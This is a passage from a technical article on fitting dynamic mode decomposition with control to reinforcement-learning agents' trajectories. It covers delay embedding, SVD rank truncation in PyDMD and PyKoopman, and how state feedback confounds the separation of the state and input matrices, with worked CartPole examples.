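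*On the Structure of Time-delay Embedding in Linear Models* (2019) proves that a repeating scalar signal with $R$ frequencies needs $2R-1$ delays on top of the current value. A pure oscillation needs only one delay, because $x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_t - x_{t-1}$, where $\omega$ is the angle per step. A signal that contains every frequency needs delays that span its whole period. Outside such cases, Colbrook notes that a closed space may not exist, and that its dimension is usually unknown if it does. Practitioners usually take a generous number of delays and truncate.

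Arbabi and Mezić prove that, for a closed space, the eigenvalues computed from delayed data converge to those of $U$ as the recording grows longer. The proof assumes an *ergodic* system, in which one long trajectory spends the right proportion of its time in each part of the attractor. The trajectory may start outside the attractor and approach it. The theorem does not cover an agent's short, restarted episodes, so it gives a reason to try delays on agents but does not guarantee convergence there.

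For some systems, no finite number of delays gives an exact linear model. The Lorenz system, for example, has three variables, and its trajectories circle one of two lobes and switch between them irregularly. On its attractor, the only eigenvalue of $U$ is 1, which belongs to the constant function. For a typical measurement, each further delay adds a function that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, so no finite set of delayed measurements is closed under $U$. *Structured Time-Delay Models for Dynamical Systems with Connections to Frenet-Serret Frame* (2021) also warns that a plain linear model on delay coordinates reconstructs a general nonlinear system poorly.

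Brunton and colleagues keep most of the model linear with a method they call the Hankel alternative view of Koopman (HAVOK). They take the SVD of a stack of delayed measurements of the Lorenz system, fit a linear model to the first 14 coordinates, and feed in the recorded 15th coordinate as if it were an external input. With this input, the linear model reproduces the trajectory. The 15th coordinate is close to zero most of the time and bursts nearly one period before the trajectory switches lobes.

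DMDc treats an agent's actions in much the same way, taking them from the recording so that $A$ does not have to generate them. Redman assumes that agents that perform well do not behave chaotically, and therefore that their Koopman operators have eigenvalues and no continuous spectrum.

### When the state is already complete

In Redman's fully observed, deterministic environments, the current state and action determine the next state exactly. Earlier states add no information about it, so including them can help only by making the relation closer to linear.

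Delays help only to a limited extent, because a linear model can only add the recorded values in the stack in fixed proportions. It cannot multiply two of them or test whether one has crossed a threshold. Modeling LunarLander requires both, since the main engine's thrust acts in a direction that depends on the craft's tilt, making its effect a product of state and action, and the legs touch the ground at a threshold. Delayed values reflect these nonlinear effects only after they have acted on the state, one step late.

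Actions complicate even this. Suppose an input $u$ also acts on $x_2$ in the example above, so that $x_2 \mapsto 0.5\,x_2 + 0.31\,x_1^2 + u$. The same substitution now gives

$$w_{t+1} = 1.31\,w_t - 0.405\,w_{t-1} + u_t - 0.81\,u_{t-1}.$$

The previous input appears because the difference $w_t - 0.5\,w_{t-1}$ contains both the square and that input. A model that stacks states but includes only the current input, as Redman's does, cannot separate the two. If the inputs are large compared with the square, the delayed copy of $w$ adds more disturbance than useful signal, and least squares will give it little weight.

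CartPole is an extreme case of this, as a hand calculation shows. With the pole at rest at the 12-degree limit and no push, the linearised equations predict the next angular velocity with an error of about 0.0007 radians per second. A push changes the angular velocity by about 400 times as much. A larger error, about 0.007 radians per second, arises because a push has slightly less effect on a tilted pole. This error comes from a product of angle and action, which no stack of states contains. Over the range that an episode allows, the four state variables and the action already give a nearly exact linear model, so delays can improve it very little.

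Past states do show which actions were taken, because each push makes the pole's angular velocity jump one way or the other. If CartPole were exactly linear, the oldest state in the stack and the pushes since then would determine every later state. A stack of four states has 16 entries, but it would vary in only seven directions, four for the oldest state and three for the pushes. In the other nine directions, the real data contain only small nonlinear effects, which barely constrain the fit.

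Acrobot swings through large angles, so its dynamics are much further from linear and delays could help more. Redman reports no fits with other numbers of delays, so how much they help is unknown. For future work, Redman suggests functions richer than delays, chiefly for abstract tasks such as chess.

### How hidden variables bias B

If some variables are hidden, delays become necessary, and the input matrix becomes harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues show why for a linear system. With $o$ for the observed part of the state and $h$ for the hidden part, the system is

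$$o_{t+1} = A_{oo}\,o_t + A_{oh}\,h_t + B_o u_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = A_{ho}\,o_t + A_{hh}\,h_t + B_h u_t.$$

The hidden part $h_t$ depends on the observed state, the hidden state and the input one step earlier. Substituting that expression into the first equation, and repeating the substitution for each earlier hidden state, gives

$$o_{t+1} = A_{oo}\,o_t + B_o u_t + \sum_{i \ge 1} A_{oh} A_{hh}^{\,i-1}\left(A_{ho}\,o_{t-i} + B_h u_{t-i}\right).$$

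A past input changes the hidden variables, where its effect persists for a while and later reaches the observed variables. Its weight, $A_{oh}A_{hh}^{\,i-1}B_h$, combines the effect of the input with the system's own dynamics. The sum over past inputs can stop once the powers of $A_{hh}$ become negligible, and this cutoff sets the number of delays.

CartPole with only the cart's position recorded makes a good illustration. Gymnasium updates the position with the old velocity, so a push changes the velocity at once but the position only one step later. Ignoring the small effect of the pole on the cart,

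$$p_{t+1} = 2p_t - p_{t-1} + 0.004\,a_{t-1},$$

where $p$ is the position and $a$ is $+1$ for a push to the right and $-1$ for a push to the left. The push that matters is the previous one. No number of past positions can replace it, because its first trace is in $p_{t+1}$, the value to be predicted. If the model contains only the current push, the fitted $B$ depends on how consecutive pushes are related. For unrelated pushes it is about zero. For an agent that usually reverses its last push, with a correlation of −0.6 between consecutive pushes, it is about −0.002, as if a push to the right moved the cart to the left. (These figures are again a hand calculation.)

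Huang and colleagues measured the damage in simulations. They built four kinds of system from two state matrices and two input matrices. Each system had 20 variables and one random input, and they recorded only 2 of the variables. They fitted models and scored how well the fitted matrices formed groups that matched the true ones, where 1 means perfect groups and near 0 means none. In their sample set of systems, DMDc scored 0.68 for the state matrix but only 0.19 for the input matrix. The input matrices that DMDc fitted to two halves of one recording differed about as much as those from different systems. SubspaceDMDc, which estimates the hidden state before fitting, scored 0.94 for the state matrix and 0.83 for the input matrix.

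The scaling problem in the SVD is one reason to delay the inputs along with the states. The derivation gives a second reason, which is that the past inputs belong in the equation. In the cart example, including $a_{t-1}$ gives the correct coefficient of 0.004. Delayed inputs improve the predictions, but only the block of $B$ for the current input, $B_o$, represents a direct effect. The blocks for earlier inputs still contain the hidden dynamics, which matters for any calculation that treats $B$ as a whole, such as controllability.

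Redman's fits avoid this bias because no variable is hidden. Their only drawback from delaying the state but not the input is that they cannot separate old inputs from old nonlinear terms. The same approach would be risky for an agent that observes only part of its environment, such as one that works from single camera images.

### Too few copies and too many

If the stack has too few delayed copies, it does not determine the next state. Two nearly identical stacks followed by the same action can then lead to clearly different states, and no model can predict both. Huang and colleagues add that a short embedding can distort the data and amplify noise.

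Using too many delayed copies adds unnecessary dimensions and makes the regression harder. Neighbouring copies are nearly proportional to each other, so many sets of coefficients fit almost equally well. For example, if a variable decays by a factor of 0.98 per step and is measured with a little noise, least squares gives the right answer with one copy. With two copies, it splits the weight almost evenly, at 0.48 and 0.49, and the model has eigenvalues of 0.98 and −0.50. The second eigenvalue describes a rapid oscillation that does not exist. It is harmless here because it is smaller in magnitude than the first, but a spurious eigenvalue is not guaranteed to be smaller in general.

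A bad choice of delays can make a comparison between systems fail. *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances* (Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that compares systems through linear fits to delayed data, using a grid of delays and ranks on three two-dimensional systems with different dynamics. The method distinguished the systems at the best settings but failed at others.

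The most direct way to choose the number of delays is to test predictions on episodes not used in the fit. Huang and colleagues divide the average error of one-step predictions by the average change from one step to the next. A score of 1 means that the model does no better than repeating the current state, as the useless CartPole model described earlier does. They choose the number of delays and the rank together, with an added penalty for complexity. The penalty grows with the rank but not with the number of delays, so only the prediction error limits that number. The range tested also needs to be wide enough. For recurrent networks trained to track odour plumes, they tried 10, 20, 30 and 40 delays and chose 40, so more might have been better.

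Another approach, following a 1992 paper by Kennel, Brown and Abarbanel, looks for false neighbours, which are stacks that lie close together only because they are too short to distinguish different states. If adding one more copy moves two close stacks far apart, they were false neighbours. The analyst adds copies until such pairs have almost disappeared. When a system has inputs, two stacks can also separate because they received different actions, so the test should compare only pairs with the same actions. In CartPole, close states that receive the same push lead to close states, so a single copy would pass. The test checks whether the stack determines the future, but the relation between them may still be far from linear.

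The analyst can also add delays until the spectrum stops changing. Huang and colleagues did this for four simulated systems, with between 10 and 200 delays. They tracked the largest singular values of a matrix that links the hidden state to the measurements, and took the highest number of delays that any of the systems needed for these values to settle. For an agent, the analyst could refit the model with one copy, two copies and so on, and check whether the largest eigenvalues settle. If a difference between PPO and A2C appeared at four copies but not at three or six, it would more likely come from the embedding than from the agents.

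### Why 4 delays in one study and 150 in another

Huang and colleagues chose 150 delays after a sweep, about thirty times as many as Redman uses. Most of the difference arises because each of their recordings captures less of the system's state. A single copy of CartPole's state contains all four variables. In the simulations by Huang and colleagues, one copy contains only 2 of the 20 variables, so determining the rest would take at least ten copies, even with perfect measurements of a linear system. The simulated measurements also contained noise, which extra copies help to average out.

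The choice of delays also depends on how long past inputs continue to affect the system. Huang and colleagues scaled their two state matrices so that the largest eigenvalues had magnitudes of 0.92 and 0.82. At 0.92, a disturbance takes about 55 steps to fall to 1 per cent of its original size, and until then an old input can still affect the observed variables through the hidden ones. When the state is fully observed, it already includes any lasting effects of past inputs.

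The recordings also differ in length. Each simulation ran for 5,000 steps without a break, so a stack of 150 copies still left about 4,850 pairs. In Redman's CartPole trials, the same stack would leave 51 pairs from a full 200-step episode and none from one that ended before step 150, so the data would include almost nothing from the early, unskilled agents.

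## Choosing the rank by SVD truncation

Stacking delayed states gives the regression many columns of data that nearly repeat each other. The truncation rank sets how many independent directions the model keeps, and this choice can change the eigenvalues of $A$.

### What truncation removes and what it costs

Suppose the stacked matrix of states and inputs, $\Omega$, has singular values 10, 3, 2 and 0.3, and each transition contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In least squares, the coefficient along each singular direction then has a standard error of 0.05 divided by the singular value, which gives 0.005, 0.017, 0.025 and 0.17. An error of 0.17 is large enough to turn a slow decay into growth, which can make the last direction useless.

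Dropping that direction removes the noise, but it also sets the coefficient to zero. Lu, Shin and Zavala (2020), in *Characterizing the Predictive Accuracy of Dynamic Mode Decomposition for Data-Driven Control*, give the cost for noise-free data from a linear system. In the notation used here, the truncated fit $\hat G$ misses the true $G = [A\;\;B]$ by

$$G - \hat G = G\,(I - \tilde U \tilde U^*),$$

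which is the effect of $G$ on the directions that the fit has dropped. The singular values do not appear in this formula. If the true coefficient along the fourth direction is 0.05, dropping it is a good trade, because an error of 0.05 replaces a typical error of 0.17. If the true coefficient is 1.08, dropping it is a terrible one.

*Characterization of elastic topological states using dynamic mode decomposition* (2022), a study of waves in an elastic material, shows both effects in a sweep over ranks. The reconstruction error falls to a minimum somewhere between 1 and 140 singular values and rises significantly above 140.

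### Which rank a setting controls

DMDc uses two ranks. The first, $p$, truncates the SVD of $\Omega$ and determines which singular values the regression inverts. The second, $r$, truncates the SVD of the next states, $X'$, and determines the size of the reduced matrix $\tilde A$. Lu and colleagues chose both by inspecting singular values, and used $p = 26$ and $r = 17$ for a heated plate with 2,500 grid points and 84 heaters.

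PyKoopman and PyDMD use the name `svd_rank` for different ranks. In PyKoopman's *Dynamic mode decomposition with control on a high-dimensional linear system*, `svd_rank` is 5 + 2, for five state directions and two inputs, so it is $p$. In PyDMD, `svd_rank` is $r$.

| Software | Setting for $p$ | Setting for $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| PyDMD | `svd_rank_omega` | `svd_rank` |
| PyKoopman | `svd_rank` | `svd_output_rank` |
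| pykoop | `tsvd_unshifted` | `tsvd_shifted` |

Redman used PyDMD with an "SVD rank" of 0.95 for CartPole and 0.99 for Acrobot and LunarLander. The name suggests that this is PyDMD's `svd_rank` parameter, which sets $r$. Redman does not mention $p$. If it stayed at PyDMD's default, which does not truncate $\Omega$, the code truncated only after the regression, by projecting the fitted $A$ onto $r$ directions.

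Projecting afterwards still removes much of the noise, because the noisiest coefficients usually belong to state directions with little variance, which the projection drops. It removes less when the actions are nearly a linear function of the state, because the weak directions of $\Omega$ then combine an action with a high-variance state direction, and the noise in them survives the projection.

PyDMD's documentation advises making `svd_rank_omega` at least as large as `svd_rank`. That makes sense for whole numbers, but with fractions it doesn't guarantee that the truncated $\Omega$ has at least as high a rank as the truncated $X'$, since 0.95 of $\Omega$ and 0.95 of $X'$ are shares of different totals.

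### How PyDMD computes a fraction

PyDMD squares the singular values, adds them up from the largest down, and stops at the first rank whose share of the total, called the *energy*, reaches the requested fraction. For the four singular values above, the squares are 100, 9, 4 and 0.09, and the shares are as follows.

| Directions kept | Share of squared values | Share of plain values |
|---|---|---|
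| 1 | 88.4% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

With squared values, 0.95 keeps two directions and 0.99 keeps three. Some authors add the singular values without squaring them, and the same fractions then keep three and four. *Extracting spatial-temporal coherent patterns in large-scale neural recordings using dynamic mode decomposition* (2014) describes its rule as a sum of singular values that accounts for over 95 per cent of the variance, although variance corresponds to the squares. If a paper reports only "95 per cent", even a reader who has the singular values cannot tell which rank it used.

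Calling PyDMD's fraction "variance" is also slightly wrong, because the code does not subtract the mean. A large constant variable therefore counts as much as a large one that varies. In Acrobot, two of the six state variables are the cosines of the joint angles, and both are close to 1 while the arm hangs down. If an agent hardly moves the arm, most of the energy in the data comes from these two nearly constant variables.

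### Why energy is a poor guide

In one example, an undamped oscillation with no input advances by 0.1 radians per step. Its state consists of a position with amplitude 1 and a velocity with amplitude 0.1, measured in distance per step. Over whole cycles the two are uncorrelated, and the position holds 99.01 per cent of the energy. Truncating at an energy fraction of 0.95 or 0.99 therefore keeps only the position. The true eigenvalues are a complex pair of magnitude 1, but the truncated model has a single eigenvalue, $\cos(0.1) \approx 0.995$, which describes a slow decay with no oscillation.

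If we instead measure the velocity per second, with 50 steps per second as in CartPole, its amplitude becomes 5 and its share of the energy becomes 96 per cent. Keeping a fraction of 0.99 of the energy now retains both variables, and the model oscillates correctly. Whether the truncated model contains the oscillation therefore depends on the choice of units.

The problem remains when delays are added. Four delayed copies of the position alone contain enough information to reproduce the oscillation, but 98.8 per cent of their energy lies in one direction, roughly the average of the copies. The remaining 1.2 per cent comes from differences between the copies, which show whether the position is rising or falling. An energy fraction of 0.99 keeps this second direction, but 0.95 drops it, even though recovering such differences is a main reason to add delays.

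Truncation is especially likely to drop unstable directions from a trained agent's data, because a good policy suppresses motion along them. For example, a hypothetical skilled CartPole agent might produce data with typical sizes of 0.5 for the cart's position, 0.3 for its velocity, 0.02 for the pole's angle and 0.2 for its angular velocity. If the four are uncorrelated, the angle holds 0.1 per cent of the energy, so truncating at an energy threshold of either 0.95 or 0.99 drops it. Stacking delayed copies does not change its share.

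Yet the angle makes the pole unstable, because a tilted pole speeds up and so tilts further. According to the linearised equations, even a perfect fit loses its eigenvalue of 1.08 when the angle is removed, leaving only eigenvalues of 1. The reconstruction error would hardly change, since setting the angle to zero adds only about 0.0001 to the mean squared error over the four state variables, a hundredth of Redman's limit.

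An unskilled agent's data could lead to the opposite result. When the pole falls freely along its unstable direction, the angular velocity is about four times the angle, so the leading singular direction contains both. A truncated model then keeps the eigenvalue of 1.08. The largest eigenvalue would therefore move from 1.08 to 1 as the agent improved, although the environment map had not changed. Redman reports a change in this direction on CartPole. (The calculation is an idealised one done by hand, and it shows only that truncation could contribute to such a change. Redman's paper does not give the information needed to tell how much it did.)

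Studies of other systems have found the same weakness. *A Parametric and Feasibility Study for Data Sampling* (2021), on fluid flow, found states that had less than $10^{-8}$ per cent of the total energy but determined how the system behaved over time. *Variable projection methods for an optimized dynamic mode decomposition* (2017) warns that the truncation point can significantly change the eigenvalues. *Parsimonious Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024) lists the dynamical significance of low-energy modes among the things to consider when choosing a rank, along with the source and quality of the data.

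Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units. In the CartPole example, this would give each variable a quarter of the energy, so a fraction of 0.95 would keep all four. The scaling also amplifies any noise in the small variables, which matters more for laboratory recordings than for a deterministic simulator.

### A threshold derived from noise

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, start from a definite model of the data. The recorded matrix is a low-rank matrix plus noise, and every entry of the noise is independent, with mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. For a large $n \times n$ matrix, the cutoff that minimises the mean squared error of the recovered matrix is

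$$\tau = \frac{4}{\sqrt 3}\sqrt{n}\,\sigma \approx 2.309\sqrt{n}\,\sigma.$$

If $\sigma$ is unknown, the analyst can use 2.858 times the median singular value as the threshold. The threshold rule gives a lower error than truncation at the true rank, because the singular vectors of a real direction barely stronger than the noise are estimated so badly that keeping the direction adds more error than it removes. For a matrix of rank $r$, the worst-case error guarantees are $3nr\sigma^2$ for the threshold and $5nr\sigma^2$ for truncation at the true rank.

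PyDMD applies the median version when `svd_rank` is 0, which is the default for its DMDc class. For a matrix that is not square, the multiplier depends on the ratio of the two dimensions. It is about 1.43 for a CartPole stack with 16 rows and thousands of columns. Because the threshold always exceeds the median, the rule keeps at most half of the directions, or 8 of these 16. If the singular values are 10, 3, 2 and 0.3, the median is 2.5 and the threshold for a long recording is about 3.6, so the rule keeps only one direction.

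Discarding half the singular values makes sense if the matrix is large and most of them come from noise. In a deterministic simulator, $\sigma$ is zero, so the version for known noise would keep everything, while the median version still discards at least half. The small singular values there come from the agent's control, nonlinear effects and overlap between delayed copies. Even with noisy sensors, a delayed stack would violate the assumption of independent noise, because the same measurement appears in several places. The rule is optimal for recovering the data matrix, but not necessarily for estimating the eigenvalues of $A$. Noise in the recorded states also biases least squares, a separate problem for which Colbrook lists several DMD variants.

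### Ridge regularisation

Ridge regularisation multiplies each direction's coefficient from the untruncated fit by $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2 + \kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the small ridge constant. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the coefficients for the singular values 10, 3 and 2 shrink by less than 0.3 per cent, and the one for 0.3 shrinks by 10 per cent. The size of the matrices doesn't depend on the data, which makes them easier to compare.

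The shrinkage is a smaller version of the same bias. If the weak direction is unstable, with an eigenvalue of 1.08, the ridge fit gives $0.9 \times 1.08 \approx 0.97$, and the model decays where the system grows. A better agent suppresses the direction further, which lowers its singular value and therefore the fitted eigenvalue. Ridge also depends on units, since rescaling a variable changes the singular values but not $\kappa$. According to PyDMD's *DMD Operator*, the library's general class has a ridge setting, but the DMDc class turns it off.

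### Choosing by prediction error

Huang and colleagues choose the rank with the same held-out predictions that they use to choose the number of delays. Their measure of error relative to copying the last value is called the mean absolute standardized error (MASE),

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|y_t - \hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-1}|},$$

where $y_t$ is the recorded value and $\hat y_t$ the prediction. A second score, a form of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), adds the penalty for complexity:

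$$\text{AIC} = \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x_j - y_j)^2\right) + \frac{2(r^2+1)}{N}.$$

The sum is the squared prediction error over $N$ test points, and $r^2$ is the number of entries in $A$, leaving out those of $B$. Both scores usually fall steeply as the rank rises and then flatten. Huang and colleagues recommend choosing the rank at the bend, then choosing a number of delays that gives a low MASE at that rank. They add that a rank slightly above the true dimension of the state often gives a better estimate of $A$.

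The AIC's penalty for higher rank matters less as the number of test points grows. With 2,000 test points (about 100 CartPole episodes of 20 steps), going from rank 8 to rank 16 lowers the AIC only if the mean squared error falls by at least 17 per cent. With 20,000 points (about 100 episodes of 200 steps), a fall of 2 per cent is enough. Applying the AIC separately to each checkpoint could therefore lead to higher ranks for better CartPole agents merely because their episodes last longer. Scoring the same number of test points at every checkpoint would prevent this.

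One-step prediction error can also fail to reveal the loss of a weak but unstable direction, because that direction contributes very little to a single step. In the CartPole example, dropping the angle changes the predicted angular velocity by about 0.006 radians per second per step, while a push changes it by 0.29. The error grows over many steps, so scoring predictions ten or twenty steps ahead would give such a direction more weight.

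Huang and colleagues also tested how the rank affects their ability to distinguish simulated, partly recorded systems. When the rank was too low, the fitted state matrices did not group correctly. Once the rank was high enough to cover the high-variance directions, the grouping was nearly perfect, even when the rank was below the true dimension of 20. This is encouraging for comparisons between systems as different as theirs. But they scored how well whole matrices grouped, whereas Redman uses the size of a single eigenvalue, which can change if one direction is missing.

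### A rank that changes during training

Redman holds the fraction constant and refits the model at every checkpoint, so the rank can change during training. Suppose the singular values of $X'$ early in training are 10, 3, 2 and 0.3, and the agent then learns to halve its largest motion, changing them to 5, 3, 2 and 0.3. The first two directions now hold 89 per cent of the energy instead of 96. A fraction of 0.95 therefore keeps three directions instead of two, although the third has not changed.

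The analyst then compares a $2 \times 2$ matrix with a $3 \times 3$ one. The larger matrix has an additional eigenvalue, which may be its largest. If the controllability rank is expressed as a share of full rank, its denominator also changes, so the share falls from 1 to two thirds when inputs reach the same two directions at both checkpoints. The kept directions can also rotate between checkpoints, even when their number stays the same. *Extracting spatial-temporal coherent patterns in large-scale neural recordings using dynamic mode decomposition* points out that the eigenvalues of a low-rank model are not simply a selection from those of the full one. The analyst therefore cannot match the two sets by discarding the extras.

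Setting $r$ to the same whole number for every fit gives models of the same size. To make them share the same directions too, the analyst could pool the data from all checkpoints and agents, perform one SVD, and project every recording onto the resulting directions. Some agents' data would vary little along some of these directions, making their coefficients there uncertain. The analyst could estimate this uncertainty by refitting on random subsets of the episodes.

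For CartPole, the equations suggest a rank of seven. A stack of four states varies almost entirely in seven directions, so the singular values should drop sharply after the seventh. Truncating at an energy fraction of 0.95 could give a rank well below seven.

Redman reports neither $r$ nor $p$, and gives no singular values. A reader would need both ranks for every checkpoint and agent, all the singular values, and the scaling of the variables. Recomputing the largest eigenvalue and the controllability rank for every $r$ from 1 to the length of the stack would be even more useful, and would take little computation. Two algorithms, with 25 agents each and five checkpoints per agent, give 250 CartPole recordings. A stack of 16 entries has 16 possible ranks, so the sweep would involve 4,000 small matrices, all computed from the same 250 fits.

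## Why feedback blurs the line between environment and policy

The agent computes every action from the state, which creates a harder problem than the choice of delays or rank, since an analyst can simply try other values for those. When the pole tips to the right, a good CartPole agent pushes the cart to the right, so most tilts to the right in the recording are followed by pushes to the right. DMDc attributes part of the next state to the tilt, through $A$, and part to the push, through $B$. If tilt and push always occur together, the data cannot determine how large each part should be.

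### Many models for one recording

Suppose the policy is exactly linear, so that $u_t = Kz_t$. Take any matrix $L$ of the same shape as $B$, subtract $LK$ from $A$, and add $L$ to $B$. The new model predicts

$$(A - LK)z_t + (B + L)u_t = Az_t + Bu_t + L(u_t - Kz_t) = Az_t + Bu_t,$$

because $u_t - Kz_t$ is zero in every recorded transition. All these models make the same predictions on the recording and have the same squared error. They also share one matrix, since $(A - LK) + (B + L)K = A + BK$. The data determine this closed-loop matrix and nothing finer.

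In the one-dimensional system $x_{t+1} = 1.08\,x_t + u_t$ with $u_t = -0.10\,x_t$, the true coefficients are $a = 1.08$ and $b = 1$. The pair $a = 0.98$, $b = 0$ fits the data equally well, although it describes a stable system on which inputs have no effect. The pair $a = 0$, $b = -9.8$ also fits equally well, although it makes the next state depend only on the input and gives the input's effect the wrong sign.

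Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, derives the same ambiguity for a system with random disturbances. The disturbances keep the state moving, but the state still determines the input exactly, so neither the disturbances nor a longer recording removes the ambiguity. Nonlinear models have the same problem. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)* (2016) fits equations made of nonlinear terms and notes that if the input is a function $k(x)$ of the state, its effect is "impossible to disambiguate" from terms of the form $k(x)$ in the system's own dynamics.

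This causes a problem for Koopman models, because a longer list of functions makes both the environment and the policy easier to describe linearly. In the limit, the list contains every function of the state, including any deterministic policy, so $u = Kz$ holds exactly.

### The example from the DMDc paper

Proctor and colleagues illustrate DMDc with the unstable system that PyKoopman's tutorial also uses, but let a controller stabilise it:

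$$x_1 \mapsto 1.5\,x_1 + u, \qquad x_2 \mapsto 0.1\,x_2, \qquad u = -x_1.$$

When the system starts from $(4, 7)$, the first variable halves at every step, taking the values 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Someone who saw only the states would conclude that the system is stable.

If $B$ is known, the fit uses $X' - B\Upsilon$, whose first row is $2 + 4 = 6$, $1 + 2 = 3$, 1.5 and 0.75. Each entry is 1.5 times the state one step earlier, so the fit recovers the unstable factor of 1.5.

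The paper does not repeat this example with $B$ unknown, but the calculation is short. In every transition the next value of $x_1$ is half the current one, and $u$ is $-x_1$. The coefficients $a$ of $x_1$ and $b$ of $u$ therefore only have to satisfy $a - b = 0.5$. Among all such pairs, the pseudoinverse picks the one with the smallest $a^2 + b^2$, which is $a = 0.25$ and $b = -0.25$. The whole fit is

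$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} -0.25 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The fitted model has zero reconstruction error, so it passes any limit on that error. But its state coefficient of 0.25 matches neither the environment's 1.5 nor the closed loop's 0.5, and its $b$ has the wrong sign.

The 0.25 also depends on the units of the input. With one state and one input, the minimum-norm fit gives $a = f/(1 + k^2)$, where $f$ is the closed-loop factor and $k$ is the controller's gain. Here $f = 0.5$ and $k = -1$. Changing the units so that the input's numbers are ten times larger gives $a = 0.005$, and making them ten times smaller gives $a = 0.495$. The magnitude of $a$ never exceeds that of $f$, so a system that the controller has stabilised always looks stable. These results assume that the software discards the zero singular value. If it does not, rounding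 error determines more or less arbitrarily which of the equivalent models it returns.

### What the inputs have to do

Persistent excitation rules this out by requiring the inputs to vary enough, and independently enough of the state, for the data to determine $A$ and $B$ separately. In PyKoopman's recording, one input that departs from the feedback rule is enough. The first four inputs, −4, −2, −1 and −0.5, follow the rule $u = -x_1$, but the fifth is 0, where the rule would require −0.25. In that step $x_1$ goes from 0.25 to 0.375, so $a = 1.5$, and $a - b = 0.5$ then gives $b = 1$.

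One departure from the rule is enough only because the data have no noise. Let $v = u - Kz$ be the part of the input that no linear function of the state explains. If the next state contains independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of $b$ is about $\sigma/(s\sqrt{N})$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $v$ and $N$ is the number of transitions. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and 2,000 transitions, the error is about 0.011 if $s = 0.1$ and about 1.1 if $s = 0.001$. The error in $a$ is roughly $-k$ times the error in $b$, so the two errors roughly cancel in $a + bk$, which stays accurate in both cases.

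Textbooks usually define persistent excitation for the input alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Closed-Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data*, give the standard form: an input is persistently exciting of order $n$ if the matrix of its autocorrelations at lags 0 to $n-1$ is invertible. A constant input reaches only order 1, and white noise reaches every order. An input can pass this test and still not help separate $A$ from $B$. For example, if random disturbances move the state and the controller applies $u = -0.10\,x$, the input varies richly but is always the same multiple of the state. Li and colleagues add that identification is not feasible when the feedback is a constant matrix and no outside signal enters it.

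For the method they use in place of DMDc on partly observed systems, Huang and colleagues require that the state explore all its relevant dimensions, that the input be persistently exciting in the textbook sense, and that there be "no linear state feedback", meaning that state and input are not collinear. They allow nonlinear feedback under the same condition. One-hot actions fail the textbook test for any order above 1, however random they are, because their components sum to 1 at every step, which makes the autocorrelation matrix singular. Dropping one component or using labels of −1 and +1 before the test removes this dependence.

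Pelckmans points out that a controller is meant to keep the output close to its target, often with little input energy, while identification needs an input with substantial energy. A skilled agent therefore tends to produce poor data for identification.

### Where independent variation can come from

Many agents themselves add some variation to their actions that is independent of the state, because they sample those actions. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a network that balances a pendulum on a cart outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution, and the motor voltage is a random draw from it. The difference between the draw and the mean is independent of the state.

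The analyst can also add a test signal. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)* recommends adding white noise of sufficient size, or giving the system an occasional large kick. Sobolic (2018) describes a version in which the model's input is the sum of the control signal and the added signal. Similarly, in CartPole, the analyst could replace, say, one action in ten with a random push and record the push the cart actually received. The random pushes slightly change which states the agent visits.

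A simulator allows a cleaner experiment, though Redman does not use it. The analyst can reset the environment to each recorded state, try every action once, and record the results. These data cover exactly the states that the agent visits, with actions that do not depend on the state.

Another method, given by Pelckmans, is to switch between controllers during the recording. Data from one controller with gain $k_1$ determine only the sum $a + bk_1$. Adding a controller with a different gain $k_2$ also gives $a + bk_2$, and the two equations determine $a$ and $b$. In the one-dimensional example, gains of −0.10 and −0.15 give closed-loop factors of 0.98 and 0.93. The gain and the factor both fall by 0.05, so $b = 1$ and $a = 1.08$.

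Checkpoints of an agent in training are different controllers for the same environment, so pooling their recordings could separate $A$ from $B$ even if no single checkpoint's recordings could. But pooling would give one pair of matrices for all of training, which could not show how anything changed. It would also mix data from the different regions of the state space that the checkpoints visit.

### What happens as the policy becomes less random

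Training tends to make an agent's sampling of actions less random. Early on, the agent has to try many actions, and training algorithms often reward it for doing so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers a Novel Control Algorithm for Mitigating Flow-Induced Vibrations* (2026), which trains an agent with PPO to damp vibrating cylinders in a flow, adds an entropy term with a weight of 0.01 to encourage exploration in the early stages. Entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are. As the agent learns which actions lead to high reward, the probabilities usually concentrate on those actions.

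Suppose CartPole's two pushes are labeled −1 and +1. If the network gives one push probability $p$, the random part of the action has variance $4p(1-p)$. This is 1 when both pushes are equally likely, 0.36 when the preferred push has probability 0.9, and about 0.04 when it has probability 0.99.

In a noise-free linear system, the untruncated fit would return the right $A$ and $B$ as long as any randomness remained. Truncating $\Omega$ changes this. Take the one-dimensional system again, with $u = -0.10\,x + v$, and let the states have a typical size of 1 because episodes start in different places. If $v$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the weaker direction of $\Omega$ holds about 20 per cent of the energy. A threshold of 0.95 keeps it, and the fit gives $a = 1.08$. If training reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, the weaker direction holds about 1 per cent of the energy. The threshold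 drops it, and $a$ becomes 0.97. The fitted system has turned from unstable to stable, although the environment and the average response of the policy are the same as before. Ridge regularisation would produce a gradual slide instead of a jump. (This is a hand calculation. PyDMD does not truncate $\Omega$ unless the user asks for it, so the effect need not be present in Redman's fits.)

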